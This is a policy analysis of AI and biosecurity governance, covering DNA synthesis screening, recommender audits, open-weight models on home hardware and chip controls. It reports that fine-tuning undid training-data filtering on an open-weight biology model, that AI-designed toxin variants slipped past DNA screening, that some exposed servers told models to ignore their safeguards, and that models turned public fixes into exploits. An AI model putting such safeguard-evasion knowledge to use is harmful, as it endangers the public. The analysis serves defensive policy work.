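Evo 2's developers left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. They hoped this would make the model poor at working with dangerous viruses, even after anyone could download it.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well excluding the data worked. The study trained the 7-billion-parameter version further on the kind of data that had been excluded, then measured how well it handled viral sequences and predicted virulence and the effects of mutations. This quickly restored some of the missing knowledge, and the released model already contained some relevant information internally. The study concludes that filtering the training data is not enough by itself.

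Recovering knowledge is not the same as being able to design a working virus, and the unmodified model looks weak. In *ViroBench* (2026), which tests models on viral genetics, the largest Evo 2 matched about 27% of the letters when it wrote short viral genes. Guessing among four equally common letters would match 25%. (A low match doesn't prove that a sequence is useless, since many DNA sequences can encode the same protein.)

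The filtering experiments on language models in *Deep Ignorance* were more encouraging, partly because O'Brien and colleagues expected attackers to struggle to collect enough dangerous text. There is less reason to expect that difficulty with viral genomes, which scientists have published for decades to track outbreaks and make vaccines. Filtering also gives those scientists a worse tool for studying the viruses that matter most.

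### How many models have safeguards

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported on Epoch AI's survey of more than 360 biological models. Fewer than 3% had any safeguard (filtered data, a risk evaluation, refusals or limits on access). The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Epoch AI's newer database covers 1,196 models released since September 2024.

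| Group in the newer database | Share with any documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| The 72 most notable | 35% |
| Frontier language models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The last row represents about 17 models. About 65% of them rely on safety techniques applied after training, 35% rely on filtered data, and only about one model screens requests or answers. Epoch AI did not assess whether any of these safeguards work.

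The true share of models with safeguards is probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI checked the 72 notable models and every entry that reported a safeguard by hand, but it relied on language models to read the papers for the rest, so it could have missed some safeguards. Many of the models also don't need safeguards, such as a tool that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. The share among models that predict how pathogens behave or that write genomes would be more useful.

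About one in five biological models is a modified version of another, and 58 of these derive from a single family, ESM-2. Safeguards could therefore start with the next generation of base models, where they would affect many later models, though the existing versions will stay in use.

### Managed access

Between publishing a model and keeping it secret, a developer can vet each user first. Such a scheme, called managed access, could run as follows:

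1. The holder sorts its models or data by how dangerous they are, and leaves most of them open.
2. A researcher applies for the restricted part, giving a name, an institution and a purpose.
3. A reviewer confirms these details and asks whether the work really needs the restricted material.
4. An approved user signs terms, then either receives the files or sends work to a model that stays on the holder's machines.
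5. The holder keeps records and withdraws access from anyone who breaks the terms.

The choice in the fourth step matters most because the holder can actually withdraw access only if the model is hosted. However, hosting may let the holder see a company's unpublished designs.

Several organisations already do part of this. Academic researchers can apply to Google DeepMind for the parameters of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Epoch AI releases its detailed data on safeguards only on request, to people with a legitimate interest. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, vets researchers who want the sensitive data behind the Microsoft study described below.

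IBBIS is probably the best example for universities to follow, because a laboratory of ten people can't vet applicants it doesn't know. A shared body, funded by research funders, could review applications for many laboratories and for databases of virus sequences. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data and biological AI tools as separate subjects for governance. That is sensible, because restricting one model leaves competing models available, while restricting new data affects every model that would have trained on it.

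No general law requires developers to vet the people who use their biological models, and models that require vetting compete with open ones that anyone can use without applying. Reviewers may also favour applicants from famous institutions over capable scientists in poorer countries, so they should give reasons for refusals and allow appeals.

### Screening orders for DNA

A design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Somebody has to turn it into physical DNA, and most laboratories order that from specialised companies. These companies can inspect the sequence whichever model designed it and wherever that model ran. A careful company proceeds as follows:

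1. It checks the customer. Under the British guidance, suppliers verify identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Customers should say in advance if an order contains a sequence of concern, meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
2. Software compares the order with known sequences. It also translates the DNA into protein, because different DNA can produce the same protein.
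3. An expert reviews any match and asks the customer about the purpose and the laboratory.
4. The company fills the order, asks for more information, refuses, or refers the case to the authorities. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, want the EU to standardise these four responses.
5. It keeps a record, so that investigators can trace the material later.

The comparison usually uses a "best match" rule. Under the 2024 American framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, software checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides. A stretch counted as a sequence of concern if its closest known match came from a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an identical stretch also occurred in an unregulated organism. The exception is needed because dangerous and harmless microbes share many ordinary genes.

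The new American policy lowers the minimum length to 50 letters. There are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of that length, so an exact match is almost never a coincidence. A match may still have a harmless explanation, such as shared ancestry or a customer making a vaccine, so a human has to review the matches that software finds.

### AI-designed proteins

Sequence matching works best when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one, but protein design models can produce proteins that look quite different and may still keep the same function. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested whether screening would catch such proteins. Working with the protein designer David Baker, they used AI to generate altered versions of the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025),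 MIT's student newspaper.

The team told a US government biosecurity official before publishing, then spent about two years fixing the screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in which thousands of altered sequences escaped detection, and the updates that followed. After the updates, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

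The improvement is real, but the two results are not directly comparable. The first trial covered versions of one toxin, while the 97% figure covers only the sequences judged most dangerous. Nobody in the study made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful, though some would probably have done nothing.

A 3% miss rate is also less alarming if suppliers keep records on their customers. If misses were independent, screening would miss both of two such orders only about once in 1,100 cases (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009). Misses probably cluster on particular designs, so the true rate would be higher. Still, anyone who tries repeatedly is likely to trigger an alarm, which helps if the supplier then reviews the customer's other orders.

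Proteins unlike anything on a list are a harder problem. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' reactions for journalists, calls predicting the danger of such future proteins a significant challenge. Developers could help by marking their models' output. Google DeepMind has built a trial watermark for AI-designed proteins, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. A watermark would help a supplier recognise designs from cooperating developers, but a protein without one could still be AI-designed and dangerous.

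### The law in late 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice, and nowhere among the three jurisdictions below does a law yet require every DNA supplier to screen.

| | Instrument | Who has to comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, through the suppliers they may use | Phasing in; full force in October 2027 |
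| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All companies selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Not adopted; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, though it addresses all suppliers and users | Voluntary; ministers are considering a law |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening software. A violation can end a researcher's funding immediately and bar them from receiving more for up to five years.

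The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that approved software has authorised, except for limited offline use. The policy encourages but does not require trade-ins of older machines, according to Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules for synthetic DNA").

It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, which is its largest gap. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work is also "subject to the availability of funding". Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers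 called for such a law in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

An American screening law would affect other countries. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and argue that rules for that market could plausibly reduce the risk posed by about half of global orders. Major Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to an industry consortium whose members commit to screening.

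The European proposal would go further than the American policy, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. It would also create an advisory group to monitor the risks of AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. In June 2026, ministers agreed on a companion law, a "Biotech Act directive" that deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, as the Cyprus News Agency (ΚΥΠΕ) reported. That agreement is not progress on screening. In Britain, one option is to add a screening duty to existing legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

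Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe analysis estimating that compulsory screening across the EU would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, about €6 for every euro spent, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how likely and how deadly a man-made outbreak would be, and nobody knows either well. The ranking is more believable than the amounts, because voluntary screening leaves out the suppliers least inclined to do it.

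Sentinel Bio, which funded Epoch AI's two surveys, sets targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of them to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep the public from learning which suppliers are weak. Regulators should therefore publish overall results and tell each supplier privately about its own failures.

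Even universal screening would not cover every route. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so regulators need to give companies a lawful way to compare suspicious ones.

### Recommender systems

At the end of 2025, Meta used the equivalent of about 0.8 million H100s for recommendation and the rest of its core business. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have trained Evo 2 in roughly two hours. Frontier safety rules do not cover this computing, and the American rule on rented chips exempts commercial recommenders, though regulators know which companies to contact.

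A recommender system may cause harm gradually, for example by showing a teenager hundreds of videos about dieting that are each harmless alone. Checking items one at a time would miss this, so an auditor has to study what the system shows to many people over time.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators the power to do that for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a platform has to take these steps:

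1. Explain in its terms the main factors that determine its recommendations.
2. Offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.
3. Assess each year whether its design creates systemic risks, for instance to children, elections or public health, and reduce them.
4. Pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the report.
5. Give regulators, and researchers whom regulators have vetted, the data they need to study those risks.

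The European Commission can demand explanations of how an algorithm works, inspect a company's premises, and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The audits in the fourth step are the weakest part. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, often large accounting firms, which mostly check compliance with each article of the Act. A platform can pass by having a sound procedure for assessing risk, even if its feed harms people.

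Independent researchers have tested recommender feeds directly. *Driven into Darkness* (2023), a report by Amnesty International and its partners, used automated TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as other accounts received. This method does not measure how the videos affect real children.

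Experiments on real users need the company's cooperation. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) relied on a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Meta had temporary measures against misinformation during part of that period, which may have made its normal feed look better than usual.

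Turning off personalisation is therefore not a reliable remedy. A regulator needs to know which harm it wants to reduce and then test whether a change reduces it.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that the app's design was addictive, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. TikTok rejected the finding, and a final decision may have followed since. A narrower case moved faster. Less than four months after it opened, TikTok agreed in August 2024 to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos.

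In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern X's recommender, but auditors cannot study a feed without data. The next month the Commission extended its investigation of X to the recommender, including the switch to one based on xAI's Grok.

Private organisations can also enforce some of these duties in court. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the feed based on profiling. The court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to find and to respect the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

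## What remains when people run models on their own machines

A court can order Meta to change its feeds because it knows Meta runs them. When someone runs an open-weight model on a computer at home, courts and regulators usually don't know. How much this matters depends on which models a home computer can run.

### What fits on one machine

Memory is usually the limit. To run at a good speed, a model's parameters have to fit in the memory of one graphics card or several linked ones. Most people save space by storing each parameter in about 4 bits, which costs some quality. Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for such models:

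memory for the weights = parameters × 0.54 bytes

The Qwen model that the LAMEHUG malware used has 32 billion parameters, so it needs about 17 GB of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500 in 2025, has 32 GB, which is enough for the model plus the text it is processing and other software, which together take about 9 GB. Epoch AI puts the card's limit at about 40 billion parameters. All of a model's parameters take up memory, even if it uses only a fraction of them for each token.

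| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Machine that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32 billion | 17 GB | One 32 GB gaming card |
| The model in the fine-tuning example | 70 billion | 38 GB | Two such cards |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 65 GB | One 80 GB H100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 173 GB | A workstation with 256 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 407 GB | A server with eight H100s |

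jyn's *a year to fix security* puts the cost of hardware for GLM-5.3-Flash at roughly $5,000 to $15,000. A small business or a criminal group could easily afford that.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long open models that run on a single gaming graphics card take to match the best models of any kind. It fitted one straight line to the top scores of open models small enough for the card and another to the top scores of all models, then measured the average time between the lines. The gap was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six on a composite index, and twelve on a ranking based on users' votes. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on a set of hard science questions in July 2025, almost the same as OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier.

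The real lag is probably longer than the estimate. Epoch AI notes that developers often tune small models for well-known benchmarks. The estimate also assumes texts of only 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the working text would fill about half the card's memory, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

Epoch AI lists no newer estimate for gaming cards among its research on open-weight models. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. Since AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, the forecast implies a lag of about two years. This is one practitioner's guess, and the lag could plausibly be longer for hacking, which involves long tasks that strain a small card. Someone with $15,000 to spend can run such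 a model sooner.

### Private servers open to the internet

Researchers can count the models running on private machines only when those machines accept requests from strangers. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts requests only from the same computer unless the owner changes one setting. Many owners have changed it, often without requiring a password.

*Silent Brothers* describes a search for such servers by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. China had just over 30% of the servers, more than any other country, according to The Hacker News (2026).

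Most of the servers were online only intermittently. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced 76% of the sightings, while 36% appeared only once. The number of consistently active servers is therefore closer to 23,000. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which a gaming graphics card can run. Nearly half the servers let the model operate other software, and at least 201 gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safeguards.

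The survey misses every server that still has Ollama's default setting, which is probably most of them, and every machine running a different program. It may also count some machines twice, because home internet addresses change. The security firm Cyera later put the number of exposed Ollama servers at about 300,000 in May 2026, according to NewMaxx (2026). The difference could reflect growth or a different method.

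People who want to hide what they do have no reason to open their own server to the internet, so the survey provides little information about them. But they can send requests to other people's exposed servers. The owner then pays for the electricity, and the resulting traffic appears to come from the owner's home or company. Warning the owners would be a cheap remedy. About a third of the servers were on large cloud platforms, which can contact their customers and cut them off. Another third were on telecom and home networks, where only the internet provider knows who the customer is.

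### Defences that work whatever the model

A model's output rarely does harm by itself. An attacker also needs a flaw in someone's software, a bank account to receive stolen money, or physical material, and other people often control those.

Control of materials is most advanced in biology, where updated DNA screening software caught 97% of the most dangerous AI-designed sequences in the Microsoft test. Hacking and fraud have no similar bottleneck, because criminals can buy the main inputs, such as stolen passwords, personal data and accounts in other people's names, from many sellers.

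Software repair has become much faster in at least one case. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). These figures don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, and few software makers have Mozilla's security staff.

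Banks can stop fraud without knowing which model wrote the message or imitated the voice. They can delay a large first payment to a new recipient, check that the recipient's name matches the account, and call the customer. Phone companies can check that a caller is entitled to use the number displayed, which stops fraudsters from faking a bank's number but not from using a cloned voice on an ordinary line. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use. Refund figures can't show whether this prevents fraud, because refunds only move the loss from customers to banks, so it is better to measure how much money fraudsters end up with.

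Criminal investigators lose one source of evidence when a model runs privately, since no provider has a log of the prompts. They can still trace payments and examine the victim's network records, and a seized computer may contain both the model and the prompts. Exposed servers make their work harder. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network, let alone the owner, for 16 to 19% of the servers it found.

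Civil liability has a similar weakness, because a victim who can't identify the attacker has nobody to sue. The model's developer is easier to find. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility, but a victim who never accepted the licence may not be bound by it. The victim would still have to show that the developer was at fault for what a stranger did with the model, perhaps after altering it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it has no results yet. It may do more good by making companies liable for insecure software than by making open-weight developers liable.

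### Controls built into chips

Some proposals would put the control in the chip itself. The most developed is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, so the timing limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

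A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A late reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow.

The Chip Security Act might not lead to location checks. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes requires only one mechanism and lets Commerce choose it, so on-site audits alone could satisfy the law without any change to the chips. In November, negotiators were considering this and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

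The industry disagrees about whether the controls would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Location checks are probably feasible for chips with a secure key and a steady connection, but a demonstration on thousands of working chips would be much better evidence than what Foster says he was told.

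Such controls would reach data-center chips long before gaming cards. The bill covers chips exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a card that an American buys in a local shop and keeps. Data-center chips also cost far more, have fewer buyers, and stay in known buildings with constant internet access. Gaming cards have millions of owners, who resell them and may use them offline. The cards already in people's homes have no such controls and will run new models for years.

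A location check also doesn't reveal what a chip is doing. More ambitious designs would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, or would limit how many other chips it could connect to. A connection limit could hinder a large training run but wouldn't affect one person using one card. A licence could stop that person, but it would also let a government or manufacturer switch off other people's computers. Deciding when to withhold a licence would require evidence of misuse from outside the chip.

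### Whether a head start can replace control

If nobody can control a privately run model, defenders might still prevent much of the harm by getting the same abilities first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, give this as Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. For any one flaw, the plan works if

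time to find + time to fix + time to install the fix < head start

AISI estimated the head start in hacking at four to seven months. For building attacks, it may have been at the short end of that range. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights within five months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview. In 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built 50 working attacks and Mythos Preview built 56, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). GLM-5.3 is further behind on Epoch AI's broader index, so it may have caught up on this skill without matching Mythos Preview in general. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open competitors.

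Mozilla's results suggest that AI can greatly shorten the first two steps, but installation is the bottleneck. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks exploit known flaws that companies have left unpatched because security teams have to test each fix and often take systems offline to install it. The exposed Ollama servers had the same problem. Ollama released a fix for a serious memory leak on 25 February 2026, but according to NewMaxx its release notes did not mention security, and many owners never realised they should update. Researchers disclosed the flaw ten weeks after the fix was released.

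Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into working attacks. Attackers already exploit some flaws within a day of disclosure. According to Digital Today, they took 20 hours to exploit one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and under ten hours to exploit one in another program, Marimo.

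GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that published security fixes can help attackers and that additional defences are useful. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model's fastest attack took 12 hours. Against the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. The same approach failed against Google Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Both browsers now update weekly, which is still slower than the attacks.

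A head start of a few months is too short for equipment that people rarely update. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning about networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners may not know what they have. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* points out that Anthropic expects securing critical infrastructure to take years. Isolating such equipment from the internet would help more than finding many more flaws.

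Restricting a model also leaves most defenders without it. Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can use strong open models in secret while many defenders can't use the best closed model. This is a good reason to give more defenders access quickly, though wider access also makes leaks and misuse more likely.

Costs may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for all their systems, while an attacker needs to examine only a few. Each Firefox attack cost $1,000, so an equally thorough search of 500 programs would cost $500,000. But a software maker has to fix a flaw only once to protect everyone who installs the update, so the burden is heaviest for organisations with software of their own.

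According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Donweb, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That counts somewhat against the most alarming predictions. But investigators often need months to explain an attack, and if the attacker ran the model privately, there may be no sign of which model it was.

The argument is much weaker for fraud. Small models that already run on gaming cards can write persuasive messages, so defenders no longer have a lead. People's trust in a familiar voice also can't be fixed with an update, the way a software maker can fix a flaw on millions of computers. Early access to a new model could still show banks which tricks to expect, but the protection has to come from procedures such as calling back on a known number or delaying an unusual payment. Banks can adopt those without waiting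 for a better model.
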